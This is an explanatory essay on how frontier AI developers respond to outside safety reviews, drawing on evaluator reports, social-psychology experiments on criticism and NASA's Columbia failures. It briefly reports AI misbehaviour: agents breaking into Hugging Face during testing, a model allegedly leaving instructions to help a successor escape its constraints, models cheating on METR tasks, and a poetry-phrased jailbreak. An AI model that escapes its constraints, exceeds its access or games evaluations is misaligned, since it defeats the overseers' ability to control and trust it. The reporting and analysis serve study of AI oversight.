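# Why AI developers resist outside criticism of their safety practices, and what makes them act on it

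## Who reviews AI developers, and what it means for a criticism to be taken up

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. They also decide, largely for themselves, how to test these models for dangerous abilities, how to guard them against misuse and when to release them. Outside reviewers often conclude that these companies' safety practices fall short. Sometimes the company responds by running the missing test or repairing the safeguard. At other times it disputes, narrows or ignores the criticism, or answers with an announcement that changes little. Outside review of AI is only a few years old, so explanations of these reactions often rely on older research in psychology, medicine, auditing and regulation on how people and organisations respond to criticism.

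Here, a developer is a company that trains frontier models, often called an AI lab. A reviewer is any person or body outside the developer's management that assesses its safety practices, including the board of directors. A finding is a reviewer's statement that something is wrong, missing or unproven, and a recommendation is a statement of what the developer should change. A developer can accept one without the other. For example, it may agree that a test is weak but think the proposed replacement is worse. Uptake is a change in the developer's practice that follows from a finding and probably would not have happened without it.

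### The reviewers

Evaluators who work by agreement with the developer usually get the most access. They include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study whether AI models could deceive people, evade control or do dangerous work on their own. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave such groups early versions of GPT-5 before its release, some with fewer safeguards, and in several cases access to the model's "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In return, the evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced on-site pilots with four outside groups.

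The evaluators differ in who pays them. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it a significant amount of free model use. Transluce is also a nonprofit that seeks donations. Apollo asks developers for a fair market price and refuses any fee that depends on the result (Apollo Research, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission), with outside investors and a separate team building safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). None of these groups can compel a developer to do anything. When four developers let METR assess the AI agents they used internally, each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its confidential information, according to METR's *Frontier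 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Government safety institutes have public money and official standing, but most depend on developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. The institute says its funding is £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the British institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models. The British AI minister has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory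 AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Other arms of government can enforce their decisions. Founders Pledge (2026), a philanthropic organisation, describes the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

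That index is itself a review that needs nobody's permission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had seven experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators and write recommendations for each company. The experts worked from public documents and a survey, which only five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Raters can publish what they like and compare companies by name, but they mostly see what developers choose to show. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

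Universities, newsrooms or subscribers pay independent researchers and journalists, who also can apply pressure only through publicity. They can still find real faults because anyone can test a public product. The New York Times, for example, mentions Italian academics who got bomb-related instructions out of a model by phrasing the request as poetry.

Boards of directors, by contrast, have formal authority over management and can ask for confidential documents. The company pays any fees directors receive. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its oversight of the business after the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). However, formal authority may not give a board much influence. Weiss (2026), a legal scholar, argues that outside decision-makers with a public mission often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to a start-up's founders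 and investors.

### From access to publication

A criticism passes through several stages before the public can see that it worked, and it can fail at any of them. The reviewer gets access, makes a finding and delivers it to the developer. The developer accepts the finding and changes something. Someone verifies the change, and someone publishes the result. The order varies. A rating project, for example, publishes before the developer has done anything.

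Outside reviewers may get too little access from the start. Apollo said in December 2026 that OpenAI had restricted its access during a four-month pilot, and the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding on whether models would act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

A competent reviewer can miss a problem if given access to the wrong thing. Evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem arose so early in development that no test of a final version could have caught it. Apollo wants the deeper access that this argument supports, but the point about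 timing holds regardless.

One well-documented review illustrates most of the later stages. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download and retrain. It tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the company's own "High" danger threshold in biology or hacking, and it asked outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

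OpenAI told reviewers from the start that a recommendation was in scope only if the company could carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. A reviewer who thought the experiments needed three months of extra work could not raise that criticism through this process.

At the next stage, acceptance, OpenAI took up two of the six additional evaluations or benchmarks that METR proposed, by METR's own count. OpenAI may have had good reasons for declining the other four, but those proposals went no further.

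Even a change that a developer has announced or made may not last, so reviewers who count it as progress may later have to revise their assessment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds.

METR could report but not verify OpenAI's response to one of its urgent points, a request for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process" and later said it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure.

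In its passage on how OpenAI had responded about those criteria, METR's draft mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so, and says that its conclusions did not change. But readers lost evidence on the one urgent recommendation that METR regarded as only partly addressed.

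### Four ways to respond

Developers' answers to a criticism fall roughly into four types, and a single review can draw several of them.

A criticism leads to real change when the developer alters the practice itself. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test of a model's ability to spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to its retraining data. Xander Davies, who leads a team at the British institute that attacks models' safeguards, described similar exchanges to The New York Times. He said that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

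Symbolic adoption means announcing agreement, or a new policy, without changing the practice that drew the criticism. It is hard to identify early because a first step and an empty gesture can look alike. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but judges that it does not meet Altman's commitment. It is too early to call the pilot symbolic, since outsiders did gain new access, but the label will fit better if the pilot ends and the access never widens.

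In a reasoned rejection, the developer declines to act on a finding and gives reasons that address it. OpenAI published one list of the gpt-oss recommendations it had carried out and another of those it had not, and says it gave reasons for the refusals. Readers and reviewers can challenge reasons like these.

Defensive rejection protects the developer from a criticism without addressing it. The company may question the reviewer's motives, answer an easier question, or assert that its own process is sound. Outsiders cannot see the company's motives, so they have to judge its reply by whether it gives a relevant reason that someone else could check. OpenAI's answer about its internal thresholds does poorly by this standard, although a company might have good reasons to keep a threshold confidential.

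Developers are sometimes right to reject a criticism, because measurements of AI models can depend heavily on how the tests are scored. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete about half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts at cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, eWeek reported in July 2026. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A developer could fairly object to an alarming headline based on either number.

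Reviewers can also lack context. A rating project that works from public documents may mark a safeguard as absent when the company has one but has not described it, which the company could fix by publishing a description. Even a correct finding can come with a recommendation that wastes scarce staff time or creates a new weakness elsewhere. Accepting every criticism would therefore not be good practice, and a high acceptance rate is a doubtful goal.

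### Counting uptake

Suppose a reviewer makes ten recommendations. The developer accepts seven and carries out five of those. An independent party checks two of the five and confirms that the developer carried them out.

| Step | Number | Share of all ten | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 10 | 100% | |
| Accepted | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| Carried out | 5 | 50% | 71% |
| Independently checked | 2 | 20% | 40% |

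The developer can truthfully announce an acceptance rate of 70%, although the implementation rate is 50% and the verified rate is 20%. The verified rate is a minimum, since the three unchecked changes may also be real. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which rate it is and what it is a share of, because the developer could also truthfully report "71% implemented" by leaving out the recommendations it refused.

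The adoption rate for a single review can vary with who counts and which recommendations are included. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations (53%), but the figures in METR's own summary add up to eight (47%). Of the six urgent recommendations, METR counts five as implemented (83%).

These rates are more seriously misleading if reviewers ask only for what they expect to get. Suppose the invented reviewer had drafted fifteen recommendations and deleted five as hopeless. If all fifteen had gone to the developer and it had made the same five changes, the implementation rate would have been 33% instead of 50%. If the reviewer had asked for only those five changes, the rate would have been 100%, even though the developer would have acted the same way in every case. OpenAI's 14-day rule had a similar effect on the gpt-oss review because it meant the count excluded slow and expensive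 requests, which are presumably the ones a company most wants to refuse.

The developer may also have planned the change already. Say that four of the five changes in the example were on its schedule before the reviewer arrived, and that it would have made none of the others. The effect of the review is then the share of recommendations carried out with the review, minus the share that the developer would have carried out anyway:

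5/10 − 4/10 = 1/10

If managers implement 50% of a reviewer's recommendations but would have implemented 40% anyway, uptake is 10%. Uptake can be negative if criticism makes managers more resistant and they drop a change they had planned to make.

The count can also understate a review's effect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards beforehand. If a company fixes a fault because a reviewer is coming, the fault never appears among the recommendations, so the fix isn't counted.

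Judging a criticism's effect therefore requires estimating what the developer would have done without it. Someone with access can see what the developer did after receiving the criticism, but nobody can observe what the same company would have done otherwise. Other causes could also explain a change. OpenAI revised its gpt-oss experiments after hearing from METR and other outside reviewers, so several groups could claim the same improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Altman promised employee-level access in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, which makes competition at least as plausible a cause as anything a critic wrote.

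If a developer gave a third party a dated list of its plans before the reviewer delivered any findings, the list would help establish which changes were already coming. Comparing the developer with similar organisations that received no criticism would provide stronger evidence, and the evidence would be strongest if the organisations to be criticised were chosen at random. Such comparisons are hard to make in frontier AI because there are few developers, they watch one another closely, and each can read the public criticism of its rivals. Researchers have been able to make these comparisons among hospitals and regulated firms, which exist in large numbers.

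## Why organisations reject criticism from outside

In experiments on individuals, people usually reject a criticism more readily from an outsider than from a member of their own group. The social psychologist Matthew Hornsey named this pattern the intergroup sensitivity effect. Researchers can keep the words of a criticism the same and change only who appears to have said them, so these experiments are better at explaining why people reject criticism than studies of hospitals and regulated firms, which can show whether criticism changed what an organisation did.

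### The same words from an insider and an outsider

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script in which someone made negative or positive comments about Australia. They took criticism surprisingly well from a fellow Australian but became defensive when the speaker was foreign. University students reacted the same way to comments about university students.

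Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether people reject criticism from foreigners simply because they think foreigners know too little to judge. Participants read an interview transcript in which the speaker called Australians racist, intolerant and uncultured. Only 5% strongly disagreed when they thought the speaker was Australian, but half did when they thought the speaker was English, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004). They were just as defensive towards a foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as towards one who had never been there. Hornsey attributed the defensiveness to suspicion about motives, since people assume that an insider means well and an outsider wants to do damage.

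The early studies may have overestimated the effect. Psychologists often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) puts the typical effect on earlier questionnaires at between 0.63 and 1.0, which is large. But *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2021) points out that most of the classic studies had too few participants to give reliable results.

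The 2025 dataset comes from a much larger experiment, which Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025) analyse in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*. They recruited 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan through a commercial survey panel. Each participant read four short comments about people from a particular country. Software randomly attributed each comment either to someone from that country or to a foreigner. Participants rated the comment and its writer, then awarded the writer between 0 and 12 tickets in a lottery for about US$50. They received one ticket for every two they gave away, so participants who gave the writer nothing gave up the six they could have earned.

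| What participants judged | Effect (*d*) when the comment was about their own country | Effect (*d*) when it was about another country |
|---|---|---|
| How constructive the comment was | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| How threatening it was | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The writer's qualities | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Their anger at the writer | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Lottery tickets awarded | 0.20 | 0.15 |

These differences all counted against the outsider, and all were small. If individual differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 means about 58 people in 100 would treat the outsider worse than the insider, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The comments were also closer to insults than to reasoned findings. One said people from the country were dim-witted, and another said they would cheat at any opportunity.

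### Loyalty or a rule about who may criticise

Researchers disagree about the cause. People may be defending a group they value, or they may believe that one should criticise only one's own group, and apply that rule even when they have no stake in the matter. The right-hand column of the table favours the second explanation, since participants also marked down foreigners who criticised a country that wasn't the participants' own. Chinese participants fit the first explanation better. They reacted more strongly than the others to foreign criticism of China, but gave outsiders and insiders almost the same number of tickets when the target was another country.

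*Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2019) tested the two explanations in three survey experiments about the European refugee debate, with 808, 404 and 369 Dutch participants. Each participant read about a man who had called either the Dutch or refugees "the problem" on a poster he put up. He had either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name, and in the third experiment the man with the Middle Eastern name was a former refugee.

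In the first experiment, participants agreed more with whichever critic blamed his own group. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Dutch critic's average score for agreement was 3.75 when he blamed the Dutch and 2.96 when he blamed refugees. The other critic scored 3.21 when he blamed refugees, his own group, and 2.92 when he blamed the Dutch. Simple favouritism doesn't explain this result, because participants should then have preferred the Dutch critic whatever his poster said.

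The effects were again small. Whether the critic belonged to the group he criticised explained roughly 1% to 5% of the variation in answers. The effects were weakest in the second experiment, where participants agreed with outside critics 0.40 points less than with inside critics on the seven-point scale. Adelman and Verkuyten calculated that about half of this gap was associated with a belief that the outsider's message was less constructive, and most of the rest with a belief that he was less well informed. However, they did not vary these beliefs experimentally, so participants may have decided that the critic was ignorant because they disliked his message.

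Defensiveness can also take time away from people's work. Thürmer and McCrea (2022) summarise five experiments with 656 people in *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution*. Group members were more likely to put arguing against a criticism ahead of their own tasks when the critic was an outsider. In two of the experiments, affirming the group in another way reduced the arguing. But that remedy doesn't look dependable. *How to improve group affirmation manipulations*, a meta-analysis, statistically combines 92 experiments in which people under some threat first affirmed their group's strengths or values. The average effect was close to zero, with large differences between experiments.

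The studies closest to organisational life asked employees about criticism they had received at work. In *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve* (Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers, 2021), 196 people recalled one criticism from a member of their own group and one from an outsider, excluding their boss. They rated how far they had accepted each criticism and changed their behaviour because of it. Insiders' criticism scored 3.93 out of 7 and outsiders' 3.24. A second study, with 385 people, again found more suspicion of outsiders, but the difference in motivation to improve was small enough to be chance. Participants in both studies chose which episodes to describe and reported from memory how they had changed, which may differ from what colleagues would have observed.

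### When criticism from one's own group hurts more

Other experiments seem to point the other way. In *Falling on deaf ears*, Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2023) gave people positive and negative evaluations of their character, supposedly from members of their own group or another one. In both studies, with 194 and 49 participants, negative feedback upset people more when it came from their own group. Brain recordings in the smaller study also indicated that people paid more attention to insiders' messages at an early stage.

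*Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* (2024), by the same team, explains the apparent contradiction by saying that the 2023 experiments captured an immediate emotional reaction, whereas most research on outside criticism asks for a considered judgement of the critic or the message. People may be hurt by an insider's criticism because they care what insiders think, and still consider an outsider's criticism less fair. Two small experiments in the 2024 paper also suggest that critics seem fairer if they say they want to help.

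A developer's staff may respond calmly to an outside reviewer because they don't care much about the reviewer's opinion, so a calm response is not necessarily a good sign. Insiders may not get a better hearing. *When group members dissent* (Reiman and Killoran, 2022) describes a "black sheep effect", in which people react more negatively to a dissenter from their own group than to an outsider with the same opinion.

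### Feedback that lowers performance

Even when people listen to feedback, it may not improve their work. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 measured effects from 23,663 observations in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996). Most of the studies compared people who received information about their performance with people who received none. Feedback improved performance by an average *d* of 0.41, which means the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse.

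Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works by directing a person's attention to the details of a task, to the goal of doing it well, or to the self, meaning questions such as whether one is competent and what others think. Attention to the self takes effort away from the work and brings up emotions that interfere with it. In line with this, they found that feedback helped more when it included the correct solution and less when it threatened people's self-esteem. Praise also reduced the benefit, presumably because it too makes people think about themselves. Whether feedback was positive or negative did not explain why it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

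If a reviewer tells an engineer that a biology test marks four correct answers as wrong, the engineer can fix the test. If the reviewer says instead that the team is careless about biological risk, the engineer has to think about the team's reputation first, and they may never discuss the test. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary. The research they combined mostly concerned individuals doing defined, often simple tasks, so it is weak evidence of how a company decides whether to pay for a new safeguard.

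### From people to organisations

Organisations can block criticism even when many of their members privately agree with it. Chris Argyris, who studied how companies learn, used the term "defensive routine" for any policy or habit that protects people from embarrassment or threat and, in doing so, prevents them from finding its cause. A typical routine begins with a mixed message, such as a manager asking for a frank safety review while making it clear that the release date will not move. Everyone acts as if the two messages were compatible, and nobody mentions the contradiction or the fact that it is off limits. An outside reviewer who points it out embarrasses both the manager and the people who kept quiet.

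In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991), Argyris described consultants at a leading firm who were enthusiastic about improvement until the discussion turned to their own performance, when they blamed unclear goals, insensitive managers and difficult clients. Argyris thought that highly successful professionals are especially prone to this because they have rarely failed and so have little practice in learning from failure. This could easily apply to AI researchers. But his evidence came largely from companies he advised, without a comparison group, and doesn't show how common this defensiveness is.

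John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures, such as policies, because regulators, funders or the public expect them. These structures earn the organisation legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. If the official rules would get in the way of daily practice, managers can keep the rules and let practice differ from them, which sociologists call decoupling. They then avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

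On this account, an organisation can adopt a policy symbolically without anyone intending to deceive. The people who write the policy may believe in it, while those who do the work may lack the time or money to follow it. Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory of decoupling but did not measure it, so it has to be shown in each case.

Criticism can also conflict with how members see their organisation. Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer studied eight leading American business schools after *Business Week* published its 1992 rankings (*Members' Responses to Organizational Identity Threats*, 1996). The rankings troubled members because they cast doubt on qualities that members considered central to their school and challenged their beliefs about where it stood among its rivals. Members responded by emphasising other categories their school belonged to, such as public schools or research schools,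 and comparing it with others in the same category.

These replies could be true, since rankings do leave out things that matter. But a true statement about a school's research does not address a complaint about its teaching, and once members think well of the school again, they have less reason to look into the complaint.

### NASA before the loss of *Columbia*

NASA received repeated outside warnings about the safety of its shuttles. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent body, concluded in its *Report* (2003) that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

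After NASA lost the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but the board that later investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* found that its head lacked direct authority. Safety staff around the agency still depended for money on the programmes and centres they were supposed to check. The board judged that NASA had not done what the commission intended. An outsider counting accepted recommendations could have marked this one as done because a safety office existed.

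NASA did act on some outside advice, and it moved quickly when a review supported savings it already wanted. In 1995 a review team under Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, called the shuttle a mature and reliable system and said that the agency could supervise it much less closely. NASA was under pressure to save money, and the following year it handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. The Columbia board considered it a serious mistake to view the shuttle as mature.

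In 2000 another team, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, warned against accepting a risk merely because earlier flights had survived it. NASA responded in part, and around that time it stopped cutting the shuttle workforce and began to hire again. But managers kept reasoning in the way the team had warned against. They treated foam strikes largely as a maintenance problem because foam had hit shuttles many times and those crews had all come home.

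The board's explanation drew on the political scientist Garry Brewer, who had written that NASA staff saw their agency as a "perfect place" after it landed people on the Moon. The board wrote, quoting Brewer, that outside criticism strengthened the will to "impose the party line vision on the environment, not to reconsider it". This resembles the identity threat that Elsbach and Kramer found in business schools, with more serious consequences.

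Organisations may also fail to act on outside criticism because they lack the money or time. The space shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and its managers were working towards a fixed date for part of the International Space Station. Reviewers who asked for more staff or safety upgrades were asking for money that the White House and Congress had not provided, so managers could have agreed with them and still been unable to do much.

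NASA managers did not listen to insiders any better. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers tried to obtain images of the wing, and managers did not pursue them. The board found that the engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Distrust of outsiders cannot explain how managers treated their own engineers. The board also knew that the shuttle had been lost, which made the correct warnings easier to pick out than they had been in 2000, when they were mixed with other advice, some of it contradictory.

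### How far this applies to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist partly to develop AI safely. A finding that their safety practices are poor therefore challenges a central part of how their staff see the company, as the rankings did at the business schools. Elsbach and Kramer's research suggests that such a company will respond to a bad grade with a comparison that favours it. Anthropic could truthfully point out that it came first in the Future of Life Institute's index.

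It is less clear that a strong sense of mission makes people reject outsiders in particular. Thürmer and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the effect was larger among people who identified strongly with their country, and identification made no meaningful difference in the Dutch experiments. Findings about nationality may also not apply to a company, which people choose to join and may own shares in. Some members of a safety-minded company might welcome outside criticism that helps them win an internal argument. *Who says we are bad people* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism when ignoring it would make their group look bad.

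The gap in expertise between developers and reviewers is partly real, since even the British institute lacks details of how developers train their models. In an experiment, the insider and the outsider use identical words, so researchers can treat any difference in response as bias. But outside experiments, it is sensible for a manager who can't check a claim to consider how much the person making it is likely to know.

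But knowledge did not help the foreigners who had lived in Australia. Rösler and colleagues also cite experiments by Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) in which people rejected outside critics regardless of the quality of their arguments. Developers might therefore keep calling a reviewer uninformed after the reviewer has learned enough to judge. The problem should be smallest for findings that a developer can reproduce. If a reviewer supplies a prompt that gets past a safeguard, an engineer can try it within minutes, and the reviewer's background hardly matters. Developers have no comparable way to check a claim that a danger threshold is too high or that managers discourage dissent.

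In facing competition, AI developers resemble the business schools more than NASA, which had deadlines but no rival shuttle operator. A developer that delays a release for another month of testing may lose customers, so it has a reason to refuse the request whoever makes it. Outside reviewers may also ask for more expensive changes than employees do, since they don't have to meet the budget. If developers turned down outsiders more often than employees, a researcher would have to compare requests of similar cost before attributing the difference to the intergroup sensitivity effect.

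None of the experiments tested a company deciding what to do about a safety finding. One of the original studies concerned university students. The large experiments used members of the public, and in half of the conditions the criticism was aimed at a group they didn't belong to. These participants spent a few minutes on a stranger's remark and had no product to change. Rösler and colleagues studied employees, but the criticism concerned each person's own behaviour. According to *Behavioral consequences of intergroup sensitivity* (2023), a review of this research, questionnaire answers are weak and biased predictors of what people do. The experiments make it plausible that developers discount outsiders' criticism, but they don't show by how much.

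The disagreement about loyalty and rules affects whether giving outside reviewers a recognised role would help. If people object to outsiders because they think outsiders have no business criticising, an invitation, a contract or a law could help by providing that role. If people are defending their group, a contract might change little, and they would resist a finding that threatens the company's reputation whoever delivered it. The poster and nationality experiments cannot settle this because they did not compare critics with and without a recognised role.

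It is also hard to say who counts as an outsider at an AI developer. Employees in the workplace studies most often named other work teams and departments as their outgroups. A product team may therefore see the company's own safety researchers as outsiders, and working in the company's building may gain an evaluator less acceptance than expected. Former employees who become reviewers may also have their criticism rejected, even though they know the company well. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people consider it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of outsiders. *Responses to within-group criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell) found that people judged insider critics more harshly if those critics had previously broken the group's norms. Someone who left a developer in protest over safety could face both reactions.

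## How AI developers resist, and the reasons they give

Developers can resist a criticism without arguing against it. The mildest way is to leave a question unanswered, and the most severe is to act against people who bring criticism into the company or take it outside. Developers may also dispute a reviewer's testing methods, say that the reviewer lacks context, or publish the relevant information late. They can have good reasons for any of these responses, so outsiders have to examine the reasons too.

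### Leaving questions unanswered

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that one question was whether an OpenAI model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says that both companies sent some information but were less open than the lawmakers had demanded.

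OpenAI's 31 August answer to Casar did not mention that employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Casar and 19 other House Democrats later pointed out the omission. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

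OpenAI may have left them out on legal advice, or because it thought no question covered them. Either way, the lawmakers could do little. They belonged to the minority party, and, as Stanciuc pointed out, only the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, could make the chief executives testify under oath.

### Disputing the method

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on several months of test conversations in which Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role-play, including conversations with accounts registered to minors. A Meta spokesperson called the newspaper's scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta nevertheless stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play.

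Meta's objection was partly fair, because testers who set out to provoke a failure cannot show how often ordinary users will encounter it. Their tests can still reveal that a safeguard fails, and Meta did not address that in its reply. Meta also acted on the criticism while rejecting it in public, so a company's statements alone are a poor guide to whether it is making changes.

### Saying that the critic lacks context

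The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, two nonprofits that rate AI developers, gave the industry poor marks for safety. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that the ratings did not take account of all the company's safety work.

This may well have been true, as with any rating based mainly on public documents, but nobody could check it without knowing which work the raters had missed.

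### Google's late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was "experimental". She said the company had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

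Google then published a six-page card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called it meagre, and Google published a fuller version at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises that it and other developers had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was keeping those promises.

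The two sides could disagree because the Seoul commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results. Calling a model "experimental" would be a good reason to delay its model card if the company were trying it out with a small group, but Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone with a free account within days of its release. Doshi said the safety tests were also finished, which would mean Google was not waiting for results. The public used the model for three weeks before Google published even a short account of the tests.

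### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the rival developer xAI, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. As part of the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News.

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. He said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

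Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that OpenAI issued the subpoenas to find out who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Calvin said Encode had no communications with Musk to hand over.

Kwon's reason justifies asking for funding records and messages to or from Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's conversations about a state law that was not at issue in the lawsuit. Encode refused to provide them, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Lawyers often ask for too much at first, so a broad request does not prove intimidation. But a small nonprofit has to pay for legal help as soon as the request arrives, whether or not the other side pursues it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote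 publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI has also had legal means of discouraging criticism from former staff. Until 2024 it asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from disparaging the company, and those who refused had reason to fear losing equity they had already earned. After the press reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the clauses.

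### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

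OpenAI had been looking for a leak. In September, the news site The Information had reported on Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Free Press Journal's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI's security team then called the three into meetings. It asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats used disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers say that they never shared confidential information outside the company.

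In its first statement, OpenAI said the three safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three bodies with responsibility for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

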